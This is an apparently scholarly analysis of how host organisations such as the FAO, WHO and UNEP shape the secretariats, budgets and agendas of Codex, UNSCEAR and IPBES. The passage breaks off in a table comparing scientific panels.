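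Almost 60 percent of the governments that replied to a survey thought Codex should have somewhat more independence, but only 7 percent wanted it to be completely autonomous. The Group of Eight, a forum of large economies, had rejected an independent organisation in 2000. Governments mostly wanted programmatic independence. Ninety percent said Codex should have the final decision on managing its work programme within an agreed budget, a decision that then belonged to the FAO and WHO. Some people said Codex gained credibility from the two agencies, particularly from the WHO on health.

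Most governments rated the secretariat's efficiency above average, and the main complaint was that it had too few staff and too few senior ones. But the evaluators reported a perception that it was "too much an FAO body". Until January 2002 it had not been a clearly separate unit, and its head had also worked on the FAO's other food standards business. The FAO's accounts made it hard to tell the WHO exactly how Codex had spent its money. Staff also had to use the FAO's printing and translation services, which sometimes slowed them down.

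The evaluators recommended that the secretariat leave the Food and Nutrition Division and become a separate unit of the FAO, with a more senior head whom the two organisations would appoint in consultation with Codex. They also recommended that the FAO and WHO spend about $1.4 million more per biennium on it. They considered having the WHO employ some of the staff, which they thought would be symbolically valuable but cumbersome to administer. For the science, they asked for about $2.5 million more per biennium and a joint coordinator of risk assessment, housed in the WHO. They expected this location to increase public confidence "that health is being put first". They evidently believed that an office's host affects how people see its priorities, whether or not it affects the priorities themselves.

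### What each parent wanted

WHO replied in December in a report by its director-general (WHO 2002). FAO's *Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (2003) includes the FAO management's reply, WHO's comments and a statement by Codex.

| Proposal | FAO | WHO | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put health first, under a new mandate | Accepted the priority, but noted that members also expected attention to trade | Welcomed it and wanted the mandate to mention food safety and nutrition explicitly | Codex kept its mandate and called health standards its first priority |
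| More independence for Codex | Agreed that Codex should stay within the FAO and WHO | Accepted it within a budget and programme that the parents approved | Codex endorsed more independence on the same condition |
| A separate unit for the secretariat | Opposed it, because the division had the relevant expertise | Made no comment | Not among the main changes of July 2003 |
| A more senior secretary | Called it premature after a recent upgrade | Made no comment | The grade stayed the same |
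| A scientific coordinator in the WHO | Wanted a stronger case and warned of conflicts of authority | Wanted the coordinating role and promised resources | The parents planned further studies of expert advice |

Each parent organisation most favoured proposals that enlarged its own role. The FAO pointed out that it paid about 75 percent of the joint programme's budget, and said that appointing the secretary was the prerogative of the two directors-general. The WHO wanted "increased direct involvement" and described Codex as an important instrument of its own food safety strategy. It also reminded Codex of its policies on infant feeding, healthy diets and food labels. The WHO, which did not host the secretariat, therefore pressed Codex most openly to serve its own programme.

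Like the dispute between the IPCC and its parent organizations, the dispute over the Codex secretariat concerned posts and reporting lines. The FAO defended its control over the secretariat's location and the seniority of its head. It did not ask Codex to study fewer health risks, and it agreed that more money for risk assessment was a top priority. It added a reservation about trade, as one would expect from an agriculture agency, but attributed this to members' wishes. Codex saw no need to drop fair trade from its mandate, and the FAO could not have kept it there alone.

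Codex got most of the extra money but not the change in status. The budget proposed for 2004–05 was around 23 percent higher, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report on the Financial Situation of the Joint FAO/WHO Food Standards Programme*. On a core budget of $5 million, that would be about $1.15 million, a little less than the evaluators had asked for. The increase paid for one more senior officer in the secretariat, and the WHO was to lend another. The commission would meet every year instead of every two years. Governments refused to set up a separate committee to manage the development of standards and gave the task to the existing executive committee.

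The WHO kept pressing for more attention to health. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Financial and Budgetary Matters* records that, at the 2004 session, the WHO representative said Codex should give higher priority to public health and that health and agriculture officials should work together more closely within each country.

### Staff and money in 2025 and 2026

The secretariat is still small and based at the FAO. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's page *The Codex Secretariat* lists the secretary, six food standards officers, three officers on secondment from South Korea and Singapore, a junior officer from Japan, and nine support staff and consultants. The total of 20 is up from 13 in 2002, but governments have lent some of the additional staff. None of the officers on secondment comes from the WHO, so the 2003 arrangement seems to have lapsed.

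The two directors-general appoint the secretary jointly. Sarah Cahill, who has held the post since June 2024, previously led the FAO's side of the joint expert meetings on microbiological risks. Her career fits the idea that a host supplies staff from its own ranks. It is weaker evidence that the host supplies people who care mainly about trade, since she is a food microbiologist who worked on a health hazard. The officers usually come from fields such as food safety, public health, chemistry and veterinary medicine, as well as food technology.

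The FAO, the WHO, member states and committee hosts still contribute money or services. FAO (2025) announced a proposed increase of $500,000 for Codex in 2026–27, although its overall budget for those years was flat and it was abolishing 177 vacant posts. The WHO was in greater difficulty. In July 2025 its representative told the Codex executive committee that Codex remained a high priority despite significant budget cuts, but that scientific advice would continue to depend heavily on voluntary contributions (Food Safety News, *Codex survey shows overall support but areas to improve*, 2025).

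These cuts changed which risks the experts examined. JECFA had planned to evaluate dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, at its October 2025 meeting, but it deferred them and limited the meeting to arsenic because of the WHO's budget (Food Safety News, *WHO reveals hit to funding for scientific advice*, 2025). A meeting on veterinary drug residues was also postponed. JECFA's secretariat blamed a sharp fall in donations from government agencies and said the committee might assess fewer additives and meet less often.

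The delay to work on dioxins is the clearest link in the history of Codex between a parent organisation and the risks on the agenda. It happened because the WHO depended on a few donors. It had nothing to do with who employs the secretariat, and little to do with the WHO's mission, since a health agency would hardly choose to delay such work. The same could happen at any host that pays for science from voluntary contributions.

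### Did the FAO tilt Codex towards trade?

It is reasonable to suspect that the FAO, as host of the Codex secretariat, influences the Codex agenda. The FAO has paid for most of the core budget, employs the staff and for decades did not clearly separate them from its own food programme. In *Comments Submitted to the Independent Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius*, Suppan and Leonard wrote on behalf of two advocacy organisations that the staff needed more scientific expertise, particularly in public health. They also complained that Codex had come to focus on the roughly one-tenth of food production that crosses borders, and argued that the effect of its standards on public health was unknown because nobody had collected the data.

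Health and trade are hard to separate in food standards. A pesticide limit protects consumers and also sets a condition that exporters must meet to sell their crop. Of the high-income governments that answered the 2002 questionnaire, 42 percent called Codex standards very important for protecting their own consumers, 67 percent for helping exports and 81 percent for keeping imported food safe. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 of these governments answered. Most of the industry representatives who met the evaluators wanted Codex to concentrate on science-based standards, which are mainly health standards.

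Australia, a large food exporter, also strongly supported giving priority to health. It told the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Joint FAO/WHO Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* (2003) that this would help keep "socio-political issues" out of standards that mattered in trade disputes. An agenda full of health standards could therefore suit exporters well. In July 2026, Codex adopted standards for vanilla and coriander along with texts on *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter* in chicken. Standards like those for vanilla and coriander are easier to classify, but counting them would not show whether the FAO had caused the mixture.

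The Codex secretariat was at the FAO both before and after 1994, when governments concluded the agreements that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Codex standards had been advisory, but under these agreements they could decide a trade dispute. The agreement on food safety and animal and plant health treats a national rule that conforms to Codex standards as consistent with trade law, and a country that wants a stricter rule has to justify it. Another agreement gives some weight to Codex definitions of products, and by 2002 a WTO ruling had upheld the Codex standard for sardines as the proper basis for a national rule.

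Most people who spoke to the evaluators thought that the agreements had revived Codex when it was drifting into irrelevance. Others said that discussions had become more political and that governments were sending more trade specialists. Suppan and Leonard also blamed the trade emphasis mostly on the agreements. They reported that delegates at recent meetings had brought up "trade facilitation", and that the secretariat had told them, without success, that such language did not belong in meetings about science. If that is accurate, the FAO's employees in the secretariat were resisting the emphasis on trade that people suspected the FAO of encouraging. Suppan and Leonard's account deserves some weight because they were critics of Codex and had no obvious reason to flatter its staff.

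The agenda also moved towards health while the host stayed the same. In its reply to the evaluation, Codex said that its priorities had changed significantly since a joint conference in 1991 and that it was producing more health-related standards. The trade agreements may have contributed, because they rely on risk assessment and so gave governments a reason to ask for more of it. It is hard to attribute the growth in both health standards and trade specialists in the 1990s to a host that did not change.

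The FAO could still have had some influence through the ministries that send delegates. Of the six regional members who attended the executive committee's June 2003 meeting, three came from agriculture departments, two from national standards bodies and one, Canada's, from a health department. That is roughly what one would expect of a body inside the FAO. But governments can change these arrangements, as they did with the IPCC's contact points. In 2003 the U.S. Codex Office was in the Department of Agriculture's food safety service. The office's *International Standard-Setting Activities* (2024) shows that by 2024 it was in the department's trade and foreign affairs arm, although the Codex secretariat had not moved.

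### Host governments and the power of the chair

The governments that host committees have more opportunity to shape standards than the FAO. The commission chooses the host country, which then nominates the chair and pays the running costs. The chair decides when there is enough agreement to send a draft to the next step. Suppan and Leonard claimed that some chairs had pushed drafts forward over numerous objections. They also observed that only countries with enough money could host committees, so perhaps a tenth of the members dominated the process. Poorer countries were often absent. Of the low-income governments in the 2002 survey, 96 percent took part less than they wished, mostly for lack of money.

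India made a similar complaint in its comments on the evaluation, writing that developed countries had dictated the agenda and that their industries had supplied the data and favoured the limits that Codex adopted. The evaluators confirmed part of this. They found widespread dissatisfaction with the geographical range of the data, and noted that information on farming and manufacturing practices was unavailable outside a few developed countries. A different host for the secretariat would not have produced data on Asian diets, though one with money for research might have helped.

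Two groups working on genetically modified food under the same secretariat progressed at different speeds. The committee on food labelling took up the subject in 1993, and the secretariat prepared guidelines in 1997. The United States saw no scientific basis for labelling all such food, while the European Union wanted mandatory labels. Governments rewrote the text repeatedly and in 2002 still could not agree even on definitions. A task force led by Japan began work in 2000 on how to assess the safety of these foods, and within about two years it had its main texts ready for final adoption.

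Traill and colleagues credit the task force's success to its narrow terms of reference, well-funded expert consultations and a chair who kept the discussion to health and science. They also think labelling was harder because it was a cultural question. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the chair's effect, but it does suggest that the secretariat's draft had little influence once governments disagreed, which matches what Jörgens and colleagues report about the secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention.

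The hosts' influence has limits too, because every standard must go back to the full commission. The best-known example is the dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. JECFA assessed the drug and recommended maximum residue limits for meat. The United States, Brazil and other meat exporters wanted Codex to adopt the limits, since this would make it harder under trade law for importers to refuse the meat. The European Union and China were opposed. After several sessions failed to reach consensus, the commission held a secret ballot in Rome in July 2012 and adopted the limits by a very narrow majority.

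Neither the secretariat nor its host had a vote. A few delegations could have reversed the result, even with the same staff, expert advice and building. If governments had accepted the evaluators' proposal to require a two-thirds majority, the limits would have failed. A secretariat at the WHO would probably not have led to a stricter outcome. The WHO was already jointly responsible for the expert committee and chose its toxicologists, and the committee's advice supported the limits that the exporters wanted.

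## The UN radiation committee inside the UN Environment Programme

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) estimates how much ionizing radiation people receive and what it does to them. The UN General Assembly created it in 1955, when several countries were testing nuclear weapons in the open air. In 1973 the assembly asked it to consider radiation from all sources, including medical scans, power stations and radon gas from rocks. UNSCEAR's 31 member states send scientists to a yearly session in Vienna, where the secretariat is also based. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has hosted the secretariat since 1976.

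In 2025 the Committee told the General Assembly that UNEP seemed to want it to serve UNEP's own programme, and asked for a review of whether UNEP was the right host. The climate panel never went that far in its dispute with the WMO and UNEP.

### A secretary with two superiors

UNSCEAR's secretary answers to the Committee on substance and to UNEP on administration. The Committee decides which subjects to evaluate and approves the results, while UNEP handles recruitment and manages the money under UN rules. The main outside account of this arrangement is *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), in which the UN's internal auditor, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), examined how it worked in 2024 and 2025.

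An evaluation begins when the Committee agrees on a subject at its yearly session. The secretariat assembles a group of experts, who search the literature and write a draft. The Committee comments on the drafts at later sessions before approving a text for publication. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) lists 57 experts from 20 countries for one evaluation, of the public's exposure to radiation. They estimated the average dose from natural sources at about 3 millisieverts a year, up from an earlier estimate of 2.4, largely because methods and data had improved. The secretariat supports several such groups at once with eight posts and a regular budget of about $1.2 million in 2025.

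UNSCEAR's secretariat staff are more involved in the scientific work than the IPCC's staff in Geneva, because they do much of what technical support units do for the climate panel. UNEP has advertised a temporary post whose duties match those of the UNSCEAR secretary. The holder selects the experts in consultation with the bureau, supervises their drafts, makes recommendations to the Committee on scientific matters and draws up the agenda for its sessions. Because UNEP hires this person, it has more opportunity to affect the content of UNSCEAR's reports than the WMO has to affect the content of the IPCC's. According to the notice, the holder carries out assessments on the Committee's instructions but works under the "overall supervision" of UNEP's chief scientist, and represents both UNSCEAR and UNEP at meetings in Vienna.

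No signed agreement defines the limits of UNEP's authority. A memorandum of February 1977 describes the structure, but OIOS found many parts of it outdated and the division of roles unclear. In 2018 UNEP issued a memorandum listing the services it provides to the secretariats of environmental treaties and to other bodies, including UNSCEAR. OIOS judged this too general and said the two sides needed their own signed document.

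### The complaint of 2025

Elizabeth Mrema, UNEP's deputy executive director, opened UNSCEAR's June 2025 session with a recorded speech. *联合国原子辐射影响问题科学委员会的报告* (2025), the Chinese edition of the Committee's yearly report to the General Assembly, reproduces the part that caused trouble. She said UNEP was excited to play a larger part in the Committee's future. From August, UNSCEAR would come under UNEP's chief scientist. She presented this as a chance to raise the Committee's profile, link it more closely to UNEP's programme and support UNEP's own assessment of how radiation affects the environment. She hoped the session would discuss how to do this, and added that UNSCEAR had to evolve to stay relevant.

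The Committee replied in its report that the speech might mean UNEP intended to stop administering the Committee and start receiving its support. It wrote that such a change would conflict with the independent mandate that had protected its scientific integrity for 70 years. It also quoted a 1976 letter in which UNEP's then executive director acknowledged that the move to UNEP must not obscure the Committee's accountability to the General Assembly.

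This is an unusually direct example of a host trying to use a scientific body for its own programme, and UNEP's deputy head stated the aim in public. But the speech only stated an intention. The Committee wrote only that it "might" signal a change of role, and neither the Committee's report nor the audit describes UNEP telling the Committee to take up or drop a subject. UNEP may have thought it was offering attention that the Committee had long lacked. According to a United Nations meeting record, India called on UNEP in 2002 to recognise the importance of the Committee's work and its relevance to UNEP's objectives. The closer ties Mrema described would have partly met that request.

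A second dispute in the same weeks concerned the secretary's post. UNEP planned to appoint an interim secretary, at director level, from 1 June. The Committee's bureau wrote to UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, on 7 May to object. It argued that a new secretary would disrupt preparations for a session only weeks away, and that the candidate, as far as it knew, lacked the necessary background in radiation science. It wanted to spend the money on a data analyst and a programme assistant instead.

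Andersen replied that a UN hiring freeze covered those two posts, but that a temporary appointment added no cost and needed only the UN budget office's approval. She noted that the appointment was within her authority and that the Committee's chair had observed the interviews. The bureau then wrote to the UN controller, with the support of representatives of 14 countries, including China, France, Germany, Iran and Ukraine. UNEP went ahead, and UNSCEAR complained in its report that the decision had not taken enough account of the views of the bureau or of more than 20 member states.

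UNEP prevailed in this dispute, as it and the WMO did over the IPCC's secretariat in 2012. Both disputes were about a post, but UNSCEAR's secretary helps to choose experts and supervises drafts, so the holder's scientific background matters more. The Committee asked that its chair approve the job description and requirements for the permanent secretary. It may have had some success on expertise, since UNEP's notice for the temporary post asked for a degree in radiation sciences and at least 15 years of relevant experience. UNEP probably wrote that notice after the dispute, because it placed the post in its new Office of Science.

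### Half the posts empty

By March 2026 four of the secretariat's eight posts were vacant, including the secretary's, and the holder of a fifth was on extended sick leave. The secretary had left in February and the deputy was in charge. The trust fund had been paying two temporary employees to fill gaps but could not keep doing so. One left in January and the other in May.

The trust fund held $345,064 at the start of 2024. Over the next two years, ten governments paid in $232,656 and the secretariat spent $490,791, mostly on salaries and travel. The balance was $86,929 at the end of 2025 and $3,651 three months later. The Committee postponed the session it had planned for May 2026.

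OIOS also found four evaluations running late:

| Evaluation | Target | Status at 31 March 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second cancers after radiotherapy | 2022 | Approved 2024, published 2025 | 2 years |
| Public exposure to radiation | 2023 | Approved 2024, published 2025 | 1 year |
| Studies of radiation and cancer | 2023 | Approved 2025, unpublished | 2 years |
| Effects on the circulatory system | 2023 | Approved 2025, unpublished | 2 years |

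### How much of this UNEP caused

The hiring freeze took effect on 3 March 2025 across the UN Secretariat, which includes UNEP's staff. UNEP had already approved candidates for the data analyst and assistant posts, but they could not start work, so UNEP asked for exceptions. The freeze would presumably have had the same effect if the Committee had stayed with the Secretary-General's office, which serviced it until 1976.

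However, UNEP had ten or eleven months to fill the two posts before the freeze. The General Assembly had approved both for 2024, and recruitment began in April and May of that year, but neither person had started by March 2025. A quicker host might have had both in post by then. It is hard to know how much time UNEP could have saved, since it was recruiting under UN rules during a cash shortage.

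The freeze also cannot explain why the evaluations missed their targets, because all four were due by the end of 2023, more than a year before it began. The secretariat blamed late contributions from the Committee, the time experts needed to analyse complex data, and a shortage of staff. The pandemic had also delayed the work on radiation and cancer. Some of the delay depends on which timetable is used. In 2024 the Committee praised the "timely development" of the cancer evaluation, which it by then expected to approve in 2025. The freeze better explains why the two approved reports remained unpublished and why the session was postponed.

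OIOS auditors found that the secretariat had received its allotments from UN headquarters on time and in full, contrary to the bureau's complaint that UNEP passed on too little of the budget and did so late. Money was short, as the bureau said, but the cuts were made above UNEP. In 2024 the UN released only 60 percent of the Committee's budget for costs other than staff, and in 2025 the Secretary-General limited spending to about 80 percent of approved budgets. The General Assembly then approved a 2026 budget that largely followed a proposal to cut the UN Secretariat's funding by 15 percent and its posts by almost 19 percent, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. Governments also bear some responsibility. The United Nations' *Fourth Committee Approves Draft Resolution on Effects of Atomic Radiation* describes one of their requests that UNEP keep servicing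 the Committee "within existing resources".

The secretariat also met its performance targets in 2024 and 2025, and participants in the 2024 session rated its work satisfactory in a survey. Both results are limited evidence of good performance. The targets covered delivering project reports and meeting notes on time, which a secretariat can do while the evaluations fall behind, and the survey predates the worst of the staff shortage. The auditors found nothing wrong with the payments they checked or with the accounts that UNEP sent to donors.

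UNEP is more clearly responsible for the lack of an agreement on roles and for the way it handled complaints. It had no system for recording and following up the Committee's concerns, so the bureau took administrative grievances to UNEP's executive director, the UN controller and finally the General Assembly. The Committee approved its programme for 2025–29 in May 2024, but the matching plan for the trust fund was not ready until 4 May 2026, when the fund was almost empty. OIOS attributed the delay to "differences in approach", since resolved after changes of personnel, but did not identify whose approaches differed. The delay probably did not help fundraising, because the secretariat sends the plan to governments when it asks them for money.

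### What happened to the agenda

The staff shortage affected which risks the Committee could examine. By May 2024 three evaluations planned for 2020–24 had not started, because the secretariat lacked the resources to support them. A year later the Committee decided to begin only one new evaluation in 2025, on the eye, if resources allowed. It put off a decision on two others, on the immune system and on wildlife and ecosystems, until the 2026 session, which it then had to postpone. An evaluation of medical exposure would start in 2027 if the secretariat could support the preliminary survey.

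The General Assembly had also encouraged the Committee to prepare for unplanned work, such as assessing a nuclear accident, including one during military operations. The Committee warned that uncertainty over staffing threatened its ability to respond.

The delay to the wildlife study fits poorly with the idea that an environment agency steers its scientific committee towards the environment. In 2024 the Committee called the study urgent and wanted to begin it early in the 2025–29 programme. It was also the planned evaluation closest to UNEP's mission, and close to what Mrema asked for in her speech, but the general shortage delayed it anyway. After nearly half a century with UNEP, UNSCEAR is still not a mainly environmental body. All four of the late evaluations, and most of those it plans, concern people's exposure or health.

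UNEP seems to have influenced the agenda mainly through the number of staff available, much as the WHO's lack of money delayed Codex's work on dioxins. Subjects were dropped because there were too few staff, without anyone at UNEP having to object to them. The plan to put the secretary under the chief scientist might affect the agenda more directly in future, but it had been in place for less than a year at the time of the audit.

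### Reviewing the host

The Committee asked the General Assembly to have the Secretary-General consider other hosts for its secretariat as part of UN80, his programme for reorganising the UN. Governments debated the Committee's work in October 2025. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) welcomed a draft resolution's emphasis on filling the vacant posts and suggested that assessing other arrangements for the secretariat could help preserve the integrity of the Committee's work. Japan's *Statement by Mr. IRIYA Takayuki* (Iriya, 2025) was more reserved, praising the Committee's "current functions and independent role" without mentioning the host.

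UNEP may help decide a matter in which it has a stake. Its head, Andersen, and the head of the UN climate convention's secretariat lead the part of UN80 that deals with environmental bodies, according to IISD's *UN Explores Transformative Change to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. UNSCEAR might not fall under that part, since it is a committee of the General Assembly and works mainly on health.

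UNEP has also promised its own review. In 2026 it accepted the auditors' recommendation and agreed to study "different governance options", then draft a document on roles in consultation with the Committee. It expects to finish in the first quarter of 2028, almost three years after the complaint, because the changes may require agreement from bodies outside UNEP. The secretariat is to design the system for tracking complaints, but UNEP made this work dependent on the document and set the same deadline for both.

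### Why UNEP and not the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has its headquarters in Vienna and employs many more radiation specialists. UNSCEAR's reports and the audit record that the Secretary-General designated UNEP as host on 1 September 1976, and that a General Assembly resolution that year covered the transfer from his office. They do not give his reasons for choosing UNEP or indicate whether he considered the IAEA.

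There is a good argument for keeping UNSCEAR's secretariat separate from the IAEA. The IAEA leads the writing of international radiation safety standards, which draw on UNSCEAR's findings, and its statute commits it to expanding the use of atomic energy. UNSCEAR has no mandate to recommend protective measures. Housing its secretariat in UNEP therefore keeps the people who estimate the risk at some distance from those who decide what to do about it, a separation that Codex also tries to maintain. The separation is incomplete because UNEP co-sponsors the main safety standards along with the WHO, the FAO and others.

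The separation matters most for findings that favour nuclear power. UNSCEAR has reported that, for the electricity generated in 2010, coal exposed the public and workers together to a larger total dose of radiation than nuclear power did. Critics could more easily dismiss that comparison if the secretariat belonged to the IAEA. This is not evidence of what governments were thinking in 1976. The separation has not prevented cooperation. The secretariat attends the IAEA's standards committees as an observer, and the UN Information Service in Vienna reported that the two bodies signed their first memorandum of understanding in 2022.

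The IAEA has its own budget and staff outside the UN Secretariat, so the 2025 freeze would not automatically have applied to a secretariat it hosted and paid for. The IAEA might have filled the vacant posts, but its employees would then have chosen experts and supervised drafts on the hazards of an industry that the agency exists partly to promote.

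## The biodiversity panel and the contest over its host

The governments that founded IPBES openly debated who should host it and set written limits on the host's authority. In January 2013 they asked UNEP to provide the secretariat, but made the secretariat answer only to the plenary on policy and programme. Seven months earlier, UNEP and the WMO had refused to let the IPCC adopt a similar rule.

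### UNEP's influence before it became the host

IPBES grew out of two earlier projects. One was the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a study of how changes in ecosystems affect people. It involved more than 1,360 experts between 2001 and 2005, and UNEP took the leading role. The other was a consultation, supported by the French government, that began with a conference in Paris in January 2005. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2012) reports that the consultation's steering committee invited UNEP's executive director and others to bring governments together to discuss a new institution, but did not recommend creating one.

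France then drafted a concept note, and UNEP organised meetings in Malaysia, Kenya and South Korea from 2008 to 2010. UNEP also prepared the analysis of gaps in existing scientific advice that governments discussed at the Kenyan meeting. UNEP's role fits Johnson and Urpelainen's account of how existing organisations help design new ones.

The panel's name reflects this history. "Ecosystem services", the benefits that people get from nature, were a main subject of the Millennium assessment. Bolivia opposed commercialising nature and, according to a daily report by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2012), asked for a footnote recording its reservation about the concept. UNEP had probably helped to frame the subject before anyone discussed who would employ the staff, though France and the scientists in the earlier projects also helped.

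### One agency or four

In October 2011 governments invited UNEP, UNESCO, the FAO and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) to make a joint offer to host the secretariat. The four UN organisations presented an outline in Panama City in April 2012.

Colombia, Ethiopia, Uganda and Kenya wanted UNEP to lead because its mandate matched the panel's functions. Ecuador also preferred a single host, and Ghana, speaking for the African countries, wanted to know which agency would be in charge. Mexico liked the joint offer because the four agencies had different strengths in science and training. Switzerland supported joint management but thought UNEP's administrative procedures could apply. China wanted the plenary, not the agencies, to oversee the secretariat's work. The United States also stressed the secretariat's independence, and complained that the proposed staff was already as large as the IPCC's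 after 20 years.

The chair, Robert Watson of the United Kingdom, asked delegates to separate the agencies' joint administrative work from what else they could contribute to the panel's substantive work. An agency could then contribute its knowledge of farming or education without employing anyone in the secretariat. This made the choice easier, because governments could have one agency handle the administration and still keep all four as contributors.

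African countries also wanted IPBES to become a UN body, with UNEP taking the lead in running it. The United States, Brazil, Colombia and Norway opposed their text, and UNEP's legal counsel told the meeting that a UN entity could not be independent. Governments eventually founded IPBES as an independent body and postponed the decision on its link to the UN.

UNEP's *Administering the secretariat for the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* (2012) sets out the four agencies' fuller offer, which proposed 12 posts in Bonn, at about €1.3 million a year, and made each agency responsible for administering part of the programme. UNEP and the FAO would handle assessments, UNESCO the generation of new knowledge, and UNDP capacity building, meaning training and support for countries with fewer scientific resources. All four would support work on policy.

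A management group of senior officials, one from each agency, would choose the head of the secretariat and appraise that person's work, in consultation with the bureau. The head would act "under the authority" of this group and "under the direction of the Plenary". The agencies had agreed to use a single organisation's staff rules, but the draft still listed UNEP, UNESCO and the FAO as options.

Four hosts might have kept one another in check, as Agrawala thinks the IPCC's sponsors did. But the head of the secretariat would have had to satisfy four agencies as well as the plenary, and each agency would have had a part of the programme to defend.

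In its section of the offer, UNEP also described "strong programmatic links" with the secretariats it already hosted and saw similar opportunities in the science of IPBES. Governments therefore had reason to expect that a host would want to connect the panel to its own programme, as UNEP later proposed to do with UNSCEAR.

### Choosing the host country

Governments chose the host country nine months before they chose the host institution. Five countries made bids in Panama City. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded their offers and the voting, which eliminated the country with the fewest votes after each round.

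| Country | Financial offer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Bonn) | $1.3 million a year to the trust fund; $850,000 for conferences, travel and studies; $6.5 million a year for capacity building | 24 | 28 | 34 | 47 |
| South Korea (Seoul) | $2 million a year for the secretariat; $1 million for capacity building for seven years | 32 | 36 | 38 | 43 |
| Kenya (Nairobi) | $1 million a year for the secretariat | 20 | 19 | 18 | – |
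| France (Paris) | $500,000 over three years; $300,000 for scientific activities | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| India (New Delhi) | No sum reported | 5 | – | – | – |

South Korea led until the last round. When Kenya dropped out, Germany gained 13 votes and South Korea only five. South Korea had offered more for the secretariat, but Germany had offered much more for capacity building, which many developing countries had been asking for. This may be why most of Kenya's supporters seem to have preferred Germany, although their reasons are not clear from the vote totals.

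The result also affected how close the staff would be to UNEP's senior managers. A Kenyan victory would have put the secretariat in Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. Bonn had 18 other UN organisations but was on a different continent. That distance may have given the staff some informal freedom, but UNEP could appraise them just as well from Nairobi.

### The clause of January 2013

Governments decided on the host institution at the panel's first plenary, in Bonn. IPBES's official report records "general support" for UNEP to lead the administration. In their decision, IPBES members asked UNEP to provide a secretariat "solely accountable to the IPBES Plenary on policy and programmatic matters". The decision left out the four-agency management group.

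The rest of the decision gave UNEP considerable administrative power:

| Matter | UNEP's role | Whom UNEP must involve |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Provides it under UNEP's rules | Nobody specified |
| Head of the secretariat | The executive director recruits | The bureau and the other three agencies |
| Other staff | The executive director fills the posts | The heads of the other three agencies |
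| Staff appraisals | Carries them out under UN practice | The bureau |
| Agreement with Germany | The executive director negotiates it | The German government |

UNEP would also receive contributions until the panel had a trust fund. Governments had not yet decided whether UNEP or an office run by UNDP should manage the fund. They also postponed the panel's financial procedures, because these would have to match the rules of whichever organisation they chose. IPBES therefore began with strong independence in its programme but little in its administration.

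UNEP agreed to a form of accountability to IPBES that it had refused the IPCC, probably because its legal position was different. UNEP was a parent organisation of the IPCC but only one of four organisations offering to serve IPBES, so the IPBES plenary could set conditions before choosing a host. UNEP's governing body then authorised its executive director to provide the secretariat, according to a short history by IPBES.

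The decision does not define "policy and programmatic matters" or provide a way to settle disputes about what they include. Choosing the secretariat's head, for example, is an administrative act, but the person chosen will have some influence on how the programme runs. UNEP must consult the bureau about the appointment but does not need its consent. The clause would help IPBES resist attempts to make it serve UNEP's programme, but would probably not stop UNEP from appointing a secretary the bureau opposed, as it did at UNSCEAR.

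The same plenary also limited UNEP's formal influence on topics. Governments and biodiversity treaties could send IPBES "requests" for work, but UN organisations, including UNEP, could send only "inputs and suggestions", as determined by their governing bodies. This put Watson's distinction into practice, because hosting the secretariat gave UNEP no special right to propose an assessment.

### Evidence on whether the clause worked

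The assessment topics show no obvious bias towards UNEP, but they are a weak test of it. IISD reported that governments at the second plenary chose pollination and food production, land degradation, and invasive species. An environment agency might well have chosen these topics, but so might almost any group of governments concerned with biodiversity. The pollination topic was also close to the work of the FAO, which did not provide the secretariat.

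The assessment of nature's values is more informative. UNEP had a leading role in a project on the economics of ecosystems and biodiversity, so a host promoting its own approach might have favoured a study of economic valuation. The assessment that IISD lists among the 2016 plenary's business was broader, covering the "diverse conceptualization of multiple values of nature". That wording leaves room for the objections Bolivia had raised in Panama City. The broader scope suggests member governments had more influence than UNEP on how the panel framed this subject, unless UNEP also wanted the broader study.

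The external review of IPBES in 2018 and 2019 provides some evidence about who supervises the panel. The plenary had asked for a procedure to review the panel's administrative and scientific work, according to IPBES's *Report on the review of the Platform* (2019). The panel's own experts and bureau appointed the reviewers. The secretariat called for nominations and ran the competition for an outside organisation to coordinate the review, according to another IPBES document on the review. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, coordinated it.

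UNEP's management therefore did not control the evaluation, although UNEP employees in the secretariat helped organise it. The reviewers were not fully independent of the panel, since IPBES appointed them and paid for their travel. Their later article, *The 2019 review of IPBES and future priorities* (2020), has the subtitle "reaching beyond assessment to enhance policy impact". That goal concerns what governments do with the reports, and an assessment body could miss it under any host.

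Neither the topics nor the way IPBES arranged its review can show how the clause would hold up in a serious disagreement.

The other three agencies became partners of the panel but not its hosts. The 2013 decision invited them to lend staff, as UNEP had offered to do, and the second plenary approved a partnership arrangement with all four agencies. IPBES describes the secretariat's current staff as UNEP employees, so the four-agency secretariat has given way to one with a single employer.

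By August 2023 the secretariat had 23 staff, almost twice as many as the four agencies had proposed. Technical support units, typically with three to five staff each, also help the authors. As at the IPCC, these staff work for the governments and other organisations that house the units, not for UNEP.

### The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution

Governments faced the same choice again after the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, decided in 2022 to create a scientific panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. The Assembly called for "an independent intergovernmental body" and set up a working group of governments to prepare proposals. It also invited the WHO to play a role in the group "as appropriate". The WHO had an interest in the panel because many of the reasons for controlling toxic chemicals concern human health.

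As secretariat of the working group, UNEP compared five existing scientific bodies in *Institutional arrangements and rules of procedure for sessions of the plenary* (2023). The five were the IPCC; IPBES; the International Resource Panel, which studies the use of natural resources; the Global Environment Outlook, UNEP's own series of environmental assessments; and the panels that advise governments on protecting the ozone layer.

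| Body | Who takes the main decisions | Who provides the secretariat | Staff, excluding interns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 195 governments | UNEP and the WMO, in Geneva | 14 |
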